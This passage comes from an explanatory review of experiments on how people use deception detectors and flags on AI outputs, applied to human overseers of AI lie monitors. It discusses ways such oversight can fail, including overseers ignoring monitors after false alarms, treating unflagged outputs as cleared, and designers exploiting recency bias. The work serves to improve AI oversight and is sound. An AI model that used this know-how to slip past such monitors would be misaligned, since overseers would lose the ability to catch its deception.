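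Participants adjusted the algorithm's verdicts on a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth). On average, they moved verdicts of deception 19 points towards truth, but verdicts of truth only 5 points towards deception. They also moved further from the algorithm's verdict when it was more confident, especially when it predicted deception. The researchers had expected confidence to make people follow the accurate algorithm more closely.

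Part of this result may only reflect caution. Someone who always answered halfway between the midpoint of 50 and the algorithm's verdict would differ from a verdict of 40 by 5 points and from a verdict of 10 by 20. The gap would grow with the algorithm's confidence even though that confidence did not make the person more resistant. But such caution should affect verdicts of truth and deception equally. When the researchers measured the size of each gap regardless of direction, it grew with confidence only for verdicts of deception. Something about confident accusations seems to have made people resist them.

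Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies, so a confident algorithm may strike them as overconfident. Participants who thought they were better than the algorithm did depart from it more, although the correlation was modest, at 0.34. The second is that people presume honesty, as truth-default theory holds, and know the social harm a false accusation can do, so even a confident verdict may not give them enough reason to accuse someone if it comes without an explanation.

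The *Golden Balls* results do not show this reluctance, as viewers responded more to the accusing label. When labels came first, a prediction of stealing raised viewers' estimates by 21 points, and a prediction of splitting lowered them by 11. When labels came afterwards, the changes were 9 points and 1 point. The contestants had played years earlier, so a viewer's guess could not hurt them, and stealing was a common move in a game.

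A general reluctance to call people liars would fit the judgements of weekend plans and of past events such as surgery, but not the *Golden Balls* estimates. The harm an accusation could do may explain part of this contrast, but the three experiments also differ in the kind of statement, the way participants answered and what they earned. To isolate the effect of harm, researchers would need to vary how much an accusation harms the accused while keeping the statements and the detector the same.

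### Good detectors and bad ones

The same response to a flag can show too little trust in a good detector and too much in a bad one. Loconte and colleagues report that people followed the accurate algorithm more closely than the inaccurate one, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in accuracy.

Their averages allow a rough comparison. The algorithm's verdicts were spread evenly along the slider, so verdicts of deception averaged about 25 out of 100 and verdicts of truth about 75. Adding participants' average departures from these gives the ratings in this table. The last column shows the right gap for someone who relied only on the algorithm's accuracy, treated the slider as a probability of truth and expected as many lies as truths.

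| Algorithm's accuracy | Average rating after a verdict of deception | Average rating after a verdict of truth | Gap | Gap warranted by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 42 | 72 | 30 | 78 |
| 54% | 47 | 67 | 20 | 8 |

People responded less than half as much as they should have to the accurate algorithm, and more than twice as much as they should have to the inaccurate one. Participants may not have used the slider exactly as a probability, but either conclusion would reverse only if they had read the scale very differently.

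The good algorithm had an AUROC of 0.90 by itself, but the people it advised reached only 0.76. With the poor algorithm, people scored 0.57 and the algorithm alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants lost accuracy because they gave too little weight to the algorithm's verdicts. Ignoring its confidence levels did not cause the loss, because the researchers had assigned those levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one.

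Another limit of the experiment is that participants earned nothing extra for being right, which may have made them less careful. The researchers also excluded 120 people, nearly all for failing attention checks. When they put these people back into the analysis, they no longer found that the effect of confidence on each type of verdict depended on the algorithm's accuracy.

### When the accused is an AI output

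A person who rejects a chatbot's answer isn't accusing anyone of lying, so the reluctance to accuse should matter less. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a study in which 162 people checked 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw another language model's explanation of the answer.

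The group with the full article accepted 71.5 percent of the answers, close to the 70 percent that were correct. The group with paragraphs accepted 64.7 percent, so it was, if anything, too ready to reject answers. But the group with explanations accepted 86.5 percent. Overall accuracy was 85.7 percent with the full article, 83.1 percent with paragraphs and 80.8 percent with explanations, and these differences could be due to chance.

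The groups were similarly accurate but made very different kinds of errors. The following table shows the rates implied by the acceptance and accuracy figures if exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong. It also gives d′ and the criterion c, the measures of ability and bias introduced earlier.

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
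| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

By these estimates, the explanations hardly changed people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. That might be acceptable if missed errors did little harm, but people usually check AI output to find errors.

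The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, they had asked the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. A model with more freedom to disagree might have helped more. The experiment therefore shows that people can over-trust an AI's endorsement. It does not show whether they over-trust its accusations or treat the absence of a flag as an endorsement.

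Irons and colleagues suggest that people disengage when a system recommends a decision instead of only finding the relevant evidence. People given explanations took about 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 46 for those given the full article. The people given explanations also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though they trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. The effect was largest for lists and summaries, which take more work to check than a single fact.

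A detector can also make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* reports a laboratory experiment in Rome in which 76 participants each judged 30 news items, 70 percent of them true. For the last ten items, participants saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that the item was true. Their average accuracy did not change significantly, but they rejected more true items. They also made more errors that suited their politics, such as rejecting true news they disliked.

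Manghi interprets the responses as partial mistrust, in which people use strong signals and disregard weak ones, whatever their politics. The test compares errors on items that the detector rated between 35 and 65 percent with errors on the rest. But someone who trusted the detector completely would also make more errors on those items, because a rating near 50 percent gives little guidance. The increase in rejected true news is also hard to interpret, because every participant saw the detector last and with a different set of stories.

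One of the three factors that seem to explain the mixed results on human lies, the downside of accusing a person, largely disappears when the output comes from an AI. A user who rejects a good answer mostly just loses time. Whether people choose to consult the detector still matters. A user who switches one on may follow it closely, like the judges who bought the verdict, while a user who sees flags by default may ignore them. Professional overseers don't choose to see each flag either, but they have a duty to respond, and none of these experiments tested people in that position.

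Timing also matters, and developers can control some of it. A detector that relies on a follow-up question to the model can flag an answer only after the model has finished it. If the user has been reading along, the flag arrives late and may have little effect. The developer could hold back the answer until the check is complete, though the user would then wait longer for it. In contrast, an overseer who opens a record because a monitor flagged it knows about the flag before reading, and may interpret everything in the record as evidence of deception.

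The experiments are least informative about rare deception, because between 30 and 50 percent of the items in the true-or-false tasks were false or deceptive. If only 1 percent of 1,000 statements were lies, the weekend-plans algorithm would flag about eight lies and 466 truths. If people still judged 40 percent of the flagged statements to be lies, they would be right about only three of roughly 190. People followed the flags too little in the experiment, but the same response would be far too strong if lies were this rare.

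However, the judges in that experiment could only accuse or accept, while an overseer may be able to check a flag before acting on it.

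## Is an output without a flag taken as cleared?

Most outputs a detector checks carry no flag, so how people treat unflagged outputs may matter more than whether they obey flags. Most of the evidence comes from news headlines, because fact-checkers can label only a fraction of the false stories online. When some headlines carry warnings, people tend to believe the others slightly more. This is called the implied truth effect, and at least part of it is sound reasoning.

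### What the absence of a flag should do to belief

If a detector checked an output and did not flag it, a reader should trust the output somewhat more, by the rule given earlier for the absence of a flag. If the detector never checked the output, the reader's belief should not change. Readers often can't tell which of these happened. Suppose a developer has 3,000 outputs, one in ten of them false, and checks a random third of them with a detector that has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

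| | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and flagged | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Checked and not flagged | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Not checked | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| All outputs without a flag | 220 | 2,610 | 7.8% |

If a detector checks only a third of outputs, a reader who knows this and sees no flag should lower their estimate of the chance that an output is false from 10 to 7.8 percent. A reader who assumes that the detector checked every output will lower it to 2.4 percent, and will expect about 68 false outputs among the 2,830 unflagged ones when there are 220.

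In general, if the detector checks a random share k of the outputs, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of falsehood by

(1 − kβ) / (1 − kα)

When k is 1, the formula is the same as the earlier rule, and when k is 0, the odds do not change. A reader who doesn't know k can use a guess. Some rise in belief is therefore reasonable even when nobody has explained what a missing flag means. Readers will trust an unflagged output too much if they overestimate k or how many falsehoods the detector catches among the outputs it checks.

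### Two studies of headlines

The name of the effect comes from Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They start from a Bayesian model of a reader who has some prior belief that a headline is true. The reader also has beliefs about how likely fact-checkers are to have checked the headline, and how likely they are to have made an error if they did. Whatever these values are, the model's reader believes a headline less when it carries a warning and more when it does not. (In the notation used here, this needs β to be greater than α.)

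In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online in 2017 each rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, 12 true and 12 false. One group saw no labels. The other group saw six of the false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the label Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Headlines | Group without labels | Group with labels |
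|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 0.187 |
| False, without a label | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a label | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The warning label lowered belief in a false headline by 0.033, and the absence of a label raised belief by about a third as much. This rise, called the implied truth effect, was about the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines that fit or went against the participant's politics. The label lowered belief about twice as much for false headlines that fit the participant's politics as for those that didn't, which counts against the idea that people reject corrections they dislike.

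Bayes' rule also implies that if readers see about as many warnings as they expected, their average belief across all the headlines should not change. Total belief in the unlabelled headlines should therefore rise by as much as total belief in the labelled ones falls. The results match this almost exactly. Belief fell by 0.033 for each of the six labelled headlines, or 0.198 in total. It rose by 0.009 for each of the six unlabelled false headlines and by 0.012 for each of the 12 true ones, which also comes to 0.198.

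But both changes were much too small. The labels marked half of the false headlines and none of the true ones, so a reader who knew this would have given a labelled headline no chance of being true and doubled the odds for any other headline. If the ratings are read as probabilities, belief in unlabelled headlines should have risen from 22 to 36 percent for false headlines and from 53 to 69 percent for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that many participants did not notice the small label or did not understand it. When they asked some of the participants in the labelled group about the unlabelled headlines, 21.5 percent thought fact-checkers had verified them.

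The second study used a hard-to-miss label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 participants, all of whom said they were willing to share political content on social media, whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. They told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75 percent of the headlines, and explained what a missing stamp meant. One group saw no stamps. A second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing.

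| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only stamp used was "FALSE", people became more willing to share the unstamped headlines, including the four false ones that the checkers had missed. Pennycook and colleagues found no detectable difference in size between this increase and the effect of stamping a headline "TRUE".

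When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps, the implied truth effect disappeared, as their model predicts. If checkers stamp everything they check, an unstamped headline is one that nobody has checked. Willingness to share unstamped headlines even fell below its level in the group with no stamps, which the model does not predict. The researchers take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Sharing an unstamped story may seem risky to one's reputation when verified ones are available. A drawback of marking verified items is that people also shared fewer of the true headlines that nobody had checked.

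The participants' explanations fit the model too. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 percent thought that checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0 percent in the group that saw both stamps. They were partly right, because if Snopes checked 24 of the 32 headlines and found 12 of them false, then 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines had passed a check. Only 6.3 percent of participants gave the complete answer, that an unstamped headline could be either verified or unchecked.

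### Tests by other researchers

An experiment from May 2017 found no measurable implied truth effect, but could not rule one out. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed 2,561 people six false and three true headlines. In some groups, four of the false headlines carried a tag, either "Disputed" or "Rated false", that cited two fact-checking sites. Without a tag, people accepted 29 percent of the false headlines as accurate. "Disputed" reduced this to 19 percent and "Rated false" to 16 percent.

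In Clayton and colleagues' study, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when other headlines were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they were tagged "Rated false". The effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first study comes to about 0.03 on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues say they lacked the precision to detect an effect that small, so their result is compatible with both the implied truth effect and no effect.

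It does suggest that the exact balance in the earlier study was partly luck. "Rated false" tags lowered belief by 0.34 points on each of four headlines, or 1.36 in total, while the estimated gains in belief on the other five add up to only about 0.17. One possible reason is that the tags also show readers how common false headlines are. A reader who learns that four of nine headlines are false may become warier of all of them, which would offset some of the reassurance from a missing tag.

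*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect for images. In two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total, labelling some AI-generated images in political posts made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Although the labels were about where the images came from, they also made people less likely to believe the posts that carried them, even when the claims in those posts were true.

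The headline experiments labelled between half and three-quarters of the false headlines, far more than fact-checkers manage in practice. Much of the wider research on warnings also labels a large share of false content. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, in which the labels covered a high proportion of the false posts. These experiments did not test whether the implied truth effect shrinks, as it should, when labels are rare.

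### When a language model checks the headlines

A checker that sometimes reports uncertainty adds a third result between a flag and a pass. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true and showed its answers to some of 2,159 American participants. About half of the participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the rest decided whether to share them.

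| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

If a verdict of "false" counts as a flag, ChatGPT flagged 90 percent of the false headlines and 20 percent of the true ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. People who saw the verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw none, even though the verdicts should have helped. The gap between their belief in true and false headlines narrowed by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

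Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false fell by 12.8 points, so people followed the flag when it was wrong. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points.

The second reaction could be reasonable even though a verdict of "unsure" endorses nothing, because 13 of the 15 headlines with that verdict were true. A reader who knew this, and had no other evidence, should have raised the chance that such a headline was true from 50 to 87 percent. Participants probably did not reason this way, since DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise in belief for the 13 true headlines. Only two false headlines received the verdict, so the wording of ChatGPT's answers about those two stories may explain the result.

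In a comparison group, fact checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true ones. This does not show that people trust human checkers more, because the human checks gave a correct and definite verdict on all 40 headlines, whereas ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. The researchers also collected the human group's answers about a year later.

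Another group could choose whether to open each verdict. About half of these participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened few. When ChatGPT's verdict correctly labeled a headline false, people who opened it were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. For false headlines with an "unsure" verdict, the gap was 28 points. These differences don't measure the effect of reading a verdict, because participants chose which ones to read. They may have opened verdicts on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and kept their opinion when the verdict contradicted it. But in the weekend-plans experiment described earlier, people who paid for a verdict usually followed it.

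ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and it probably gave many of its "unsure" verdicts because the news was too recent for it to know. A model that can search the web should confirm far more true headlines, so the overall result may not hold for current systems. Wrong verdicts may still do harm, though, since people in Irons and colleagues' 2026 experiment accepted most of the wrong answers that came with another model's explanation.

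### Warnings on AI answers

Chatbots commonly display a general warning that they can make mistakes. Unlike a flag, this warning applies equally to every answer, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives the reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. At most, it reminds people of the base rate of errors or makes them read more carefully.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a general warning with 419 people. Each participant read 18 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to general-knowledge questions. Six were genuine, six contained small fabrications and six contained large ones. One group saw a warning about possible inaccuracy beside every answer. The table gives average accuracy ratings from 1 to 5.

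| Answers | No warning | Warning on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the fabricated answers and left belief in the genuine ones unchanged. In signal detection terms, it seems to have made people better at telling the answers apart, whereas one would expect a general warning only to make them more suspicious. Even so, people given the warning recognised only 32 percent of the small fabrications and 57 percent of the large ones. They were also just as willing to like or share fabricated answers as people who weren't warned.

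The result was less favourable in Clayton and colleagues' experiment with headlines. A general warning at the start, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news, lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points and in false ones by 0.08. The two experiments may have had different results because people with ordinary knowledge can notice that an answer about the colour of the sun is odd, but can't tell from a headline alone whether the president said something. This fits Levine's argument that careful thought helps when people can compare a claim with facts. The warnings also differed in wording and timing, so other explanations are possible.

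In the same experiment, the general warning no longer lowered belief in true headlines when some of the false ones carried "Rated false" tags. Readers may have assumed from the tags that someone had already found the false stories, and so been less wary of the others. Clayton and colleagues did not predict this pattern, so it only hints that specific flags can cancel the caution a general warning creates.

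A flag on a single AI answer can also describe what is wrong with that answer. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) compared this kind of tailored warning with a standard warning and no warning in a history quiz. Participants answered 18 multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that drew on a textbook. A third of its responses were correct, a third had subtle errors or biased language, and a third had obvious errors.

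| Chatbot's response | No warning | Standard warning | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtle errors | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Obvious errors | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The figures show the share of questions that participants answered correctly. The group with tailored warnings did best, but the pilot had only 18participants split among three groups, so one or two careful students could account for much of the difference. That group also reported the most trust in the system. Some participants found the warnings confusing, and one asked why the system could not give the right answer if it had enough information to warn them.

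Neither experiment shows how people treat an unflagged AI answer when other answers carry flags. Nahar and colleagues put the warning on every answer the warned group saw. Zhu and colleagues did not measure belief in unflagged answers separately, and participants who saw no warnings already got every question right when the chatbot's response was correct, which left no room for improvement. To measure an implied truth effect for AI answers, researchers would have to flag some false answers, leave others unflagged, and compare belief in the unflagged ones with belief in the same answers when no detector is in use.

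### Over-trust or a fair inference from unclear labels

Pennycook and colleagues worry that warnings could do more harm than good, because each warning lowers belief in one false headline but raises belief in many unlabelled headlines (the implied truth effect). They estimate that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines would increase belief in false news overall. Their averages for false headlines give a threshold of about 21 percent in the first study and 32 percent in the second. Both figures assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size however rare labels become, and the researchers acknowledge that it may shrink if people think most headlines go unchecked.

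If a reader knows how rare labels are, labelling won't raise their average belief in false headlines, however few are labelled. Suppose half of 1,000 headlines are false and checkers label only 50 of the 500 false ones. Of the 950 unlabelled headlines, 500 are true, so this reader gives each unlabelled headline a 52.6 percent chance of being true and each labelled one no chance. Their average belief in a false headline falls from 50 percent without labels to 47 percent with them. But a reader who thinks that checkers catch 90 percent of false headlines will give each unlabelled one a 91 percent chance of being true, which raises their average belief in a false headline to 82 percent.

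By this test, the headline experiments don't provide evidence of over-trust. On average, people raised their belief in unlabelled headlines by less than the labels warranted. Belief in false unlabelled headlines rose too, which was an unavoidable result of an inference that was right about most unlabelled headlines. The same small rise could still be too large where labels are very rare. If checkers labelled only 1 percent of false headlines, a missing label would justify raising belief in a headline with even odds of being true by about a quarter of a percentage point. The first study found a rise about four times that size.

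For AI outputs, the most likely error is to misjudge what the detector is designed to flag. A monitor can check every output (k = 1) and still leave most falsehoods unflagged. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 20 were false but only five of those were lies. A perfect lie detector would flag the five lies and leave 15 honest errors among the other 95 answers. An unflagged answer would then have a 16 percent chance of being false, only slightly below the original 20 percent. Pennycook and colleagues raise a similar concern about news, because fact-checkers label outright fabrications but not slanted stories.

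Developers of deception detectors can only partly adopt the remedy that worked for headlines. A fact-checker labels a story "TRUE" after establishing that it is true, but a probe finding no sign of lying is much weaker evidence that an answer is honest. With the weaker detector described earlier, passing the check lowered the chance of a lie only from 10 to 8.5 percent. Replacing the unclear absence of a flag with a green tick would therefore mislead users. Developers could instead state which outputs the detector checked and what it checked them for.

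Clearly labeling which outputs were checked might not stop people from treating an unflagged output as cleared. The polygraph officials mentioned earlier knew which employees had taken the test, yet many seem to have treated a pass as clearance. This was the National Research Council's impression, not a measurement, but it concerns professionals who deal with rare deception, and none of the experiments on implied truth included such people.

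## Can people be told, or learn, a detector's error rates?

If people misread flags because they don't know how often a detector errs, the simplest remedy is to tell them. Many policymakers expect this to produce the right amount of trust. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, cite European Union guidelines among proposals to give users numerical measures of an AI system's quality. Sceptics reply that people may ignore such a number, misunderstand it or think they can do better themselves. People also disagree about whether users can learn the rates by watching a detector make mistakes. The experiments on these questions used a television game show and simple image tasks, not lies told by AI models.

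### Telling people how often an AI lie detector is right

Bhattacharya and colleagues used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only the real one had to answer questions truthfully. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI model's guesses, and for each transcript they could keep their own answer or switch to the model's. They earned $3 if their final answer to a randomly chosen transcript was right.

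The AI model, GPT-4, had identified the right contestant in 56 percent of 132 transcripts, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. By choosing which transcripts to show, the researchers created advisers that were right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. About half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding whether to switch, and the rest did not.

| Adviser's accuracy | Told? | Own guesses right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final answers right |
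|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| 20% | Yes | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 42% | 17% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 37% | 25% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 36% | 23% | 46% |

People who didn't know how accurate the three advisers were used them all about equally. The worst adviser lowered these people's accuracy by almost five percentage points. People who knew that this adviser was right only one time in five switched answers less often, and their accuracy barely changed.

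Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from a poor detector. The drop in switching supports this, but the accuracy figures are less convincing. Both groups with the worst adviser finished at 25 percent. The informed group's accuracy did not fall, partly because its initial guesses, made before anyone mentioned an AI, were worse than the other group's. The researchers could not distinguish that initial difference from chance, but it is as large as the loss that disclosure supposedly prevented.

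Even the informed participants relied too much on the worst adviser. Of the three contestants, the one it picked had a 20 percent chance of being the real person, and the other two had a 40 percent chance each, on average. Participants should therefore have treated its pick as evidence against that contestant, but they still switched to its pick on 14 percent of transcripts.

Telling people about the best adviser did not make them use it more. Following it every time would have made them right 60 percent of the time, but the informed group was right only 46 percent of the time. Participants who had not been told the accuracy typically expected the AI to judge three in five transcripts correctly, whichever adviser they had, so disclosing the best adviser's accuracy would have given them no new information. Barely more than a third of their own guesses were right, but they were about 60 percent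 confident in them, which gave them no reason to prefer the adviser's.

People who overrate their own ability can therefore still use a detector too little, even when they are given an accurate figure for its performance. Showing overseers their own record on past cases next to the detector's might help, but this experiment did not test that.

### False alarms and misses in alarm research

A single accuracy figure suits a choice between three names, but a detector can err in two ways, by flagging a true output or missing a false one. Operators of automated machines often can't watch every instrument, so they use alarms, which can make the same two kinds of error. Engineers and psychologists studied how operators respond to each kind long before anyone built a probe for language models. The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from this research, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024)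 explain in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*.

Zhou and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Chancey and colleagues in which operators who had heard many false alarms responded less to the next alarm (lower compliance), and operators whose alarm had missed problems were less willing to trust its silence (lower reliance). The false-alarm rate did not affect reliance, and the miss rate did not affect compliance.

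Applying Bayes' rule would produce nearly the same pattern. The table shows how a detector's results change when either type of error becomes more common, assuming one output in ten is false.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged output is false | Chance that an unflagged output is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

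Extra false alarms halve the chance that a flag is right but hardly change the chance that an unflagged output is true. Extra misses more than double the chance that an unflagged output is false, and make flags only somewhat less reliable. It would be sensible for an overseer to comply less with flags because of false alarms, and to rely less on the absence of a flag because of misses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007) that compliance and reliance are not so separate. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did. By the calculation above, people who stop trusting an alarm's silence because it sounds too often are overreacting, unless they have other reasons to think it misses problems. They may overreact because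 false alarms are easy to notice and seem like a sign that the whole system is bad.

This is a reason to worry that false alarms from AI monitors do more than waste time. When deception is so rare that nearly all flags are wrong, an overseer who has cleared a hundred honest but flagged outputs in a row may stop investigating flags properly, and may also start ignoring the monitor altogether.

### Telling people only the false-alarm rate

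Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when people learn one of a detector's two error rates. They recruited 400 people to judge whether pictures of faces were real photographs or AI-generated, and analysed the answers of 390. Each participant judged 32 images with help from one supposed detector and 32 with help from another. The researchers told participants that one detector labelled 3 percent of real photographs as AI-generated and the other 30 percent.

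There was no actual detector. The researchers mislabelled half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones, whichever error rate they had reported, so the labels gave no information about which faces were real. The experiment could therefore show how people respond to a stated error rate, but not whether the rate helps them judge better.

People trusted the supposedly better detector slightly more, rating it 3.75 out of 7 on average compared with 3.62, a difference the researchers call negligible. Both ratings were below the middle of the scale. Participants had earlier rated their trust in AI in general at about the same level, 3.61, and their trust in other people at 5.34.

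The stated rate had a larger effect on whether people accepted the labels. Half of the participants had first read about harm from synthetic images, such as fake kidnapping scams.

| Participants and label | Accepted when told 3% | Accepted when told 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No warning stories, "synthetic" | 59% | 53% |
| No warning stories, "real" | 67% | 74% |
| Warning stories, "synthetic" | 57% | 63% |
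| Warning stories, "real" | 70% | 72% |

Participants who had not read the stories accepted fewer "synthetic" labels from the detector with more false alarms, as they should, but they also accepted more of its "real" labels. That would be a mistake if both detectors were equally good at catching synthetic images. But nobody had told participants the hit rates, and the researchers suggest that participants may have assumed that a detector with more false alarms would also miss fewer synthetic images.

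This assumption is reasonable if the detectors differ only in their thresholds. Suppose both have a d′ of 2 and half of the images are synthetic. The first detector, with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, would catch about 55 percent of the synthetic images, and the second, with a rate of 30 percent, would catch about 93 percent. An image labelled "real" would have a 32 percent chance of being synthetic with the first detector and a 9 percent chance with the second. If the second detector was simply worse, however, people who made this assumption would trust its "real" labels too much. Receivers who see only the false-alarm rate have to guess the hit rate, so an overseer should see both.

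Participants who had read the stories reacted to "synthetic" labels in the opposite way, accepting more of them from the detector with more false alarms. The researchers suggest that worried people prefer an overcautious detector. But the stories did not measurably increase worry. At the end, those who read them rated the risk at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the other group. The reversal has no good explanation yet, and another experiment would have to reproduce it before designers took it into account.

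People's stated trust did not predict whether they accepted either kind of label. A developer who asks overseers how much they trust a monitor may therefore learn little about how they use it.

The experiment also shows that disclosed error rates can mislead people. Participants couldn't check the two rates they were given, and responded to them although both were false. If a developer measures a monitor's false-alarm rate on one model and repeats the figure for the next, overseers may likewise respond to the old figure even if it is no longer accurate.

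### Learning from a detector's mistakes

Experience might correct a wrong figure, but investigating flags reveals only false alarms, not misses. As with OpenAI's flag counts, an overseer can learn what share of flags are right, but not the hit rate.

People may not learn correctly even about the errors they can see. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch a supposed AI system classify 14 images. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. The system made one mistake in most groups and none in the control groups. The mistake was always a false alarm, and it came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. It was either mild or severe, as judged by a separate group of 117 people.

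At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.27 in the groups assigned to mild mistakes and 3.03 in those assigned to severe ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. Pairwise differences were clear only in the military setting.

Every participant who saw a mistake saw exactly one in 14 images, so the system's accuracy can't explain differences due to the mistake's position. Freel and colleagues attribute them to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events. A single late error is poor evidence that a system is getting worse. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity was weaker and could have been due to chance.

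Giving more weight to severe mistakes is easier to defend. A false alarm that could cause an attack on civilians is worse than one that hides a harmless photograph, and the cost rule described earlier takes such harm into account. But a single trust rating mixes how harmful mistakes are with how often they happen. An overseer who has just seen a severe false alarm may come to think false alarms are common.

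Fourteen images were also far too few for either group to learn the detector's error rate. By a standard statistical calculation, one mistake in 14 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 34 percent. Someone who saw no mistakes could not rule out a rate of 20 percent with much confidence.

Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit recency bias by arranging for a system's last outputs to be correct. A running count of right and wrong flags would make this harder, because it gives the latest case no more weight than the others. The experiment did not include such a count or test misses.

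### An instruction to stay sceptical

Developers often give a general warning instead of an error rate. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a strong version of such a warning at Paderborn University in Germany. In four experiments, 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-made. They did this for 216 images alone, and again on another day with advice from a supposed AI system.

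The AI's advice was right about 90 percent of the time for the first 72 images. Over the next 72, its accuracy fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent, then returned to 90 for the last 72. One group had read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. The other had also read that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

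To see whether the instruction helped, the researchers calculated each person's d′, the measure of ability introduced earlier, with and without advice. They then did this separately for images with right and wrong advice. The change in d′ between the two sessions distinguishes several ways of using the advice:

- Someone who follows all advice improves greatly when it is right and gets much worse when it is wrong, which is over-reliance.
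- Someone who ignores it stays the same in both cases, and so misses the benefit of right advice, which is under-reliance.
- Someone who relies on it appropriately improves when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these patterns, because gains from right advice can hide losses from wrong advice. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each d′ instead of a single estimate. This matters because wrong advice was much rarer than right advice, so the estimates for it are less certain.

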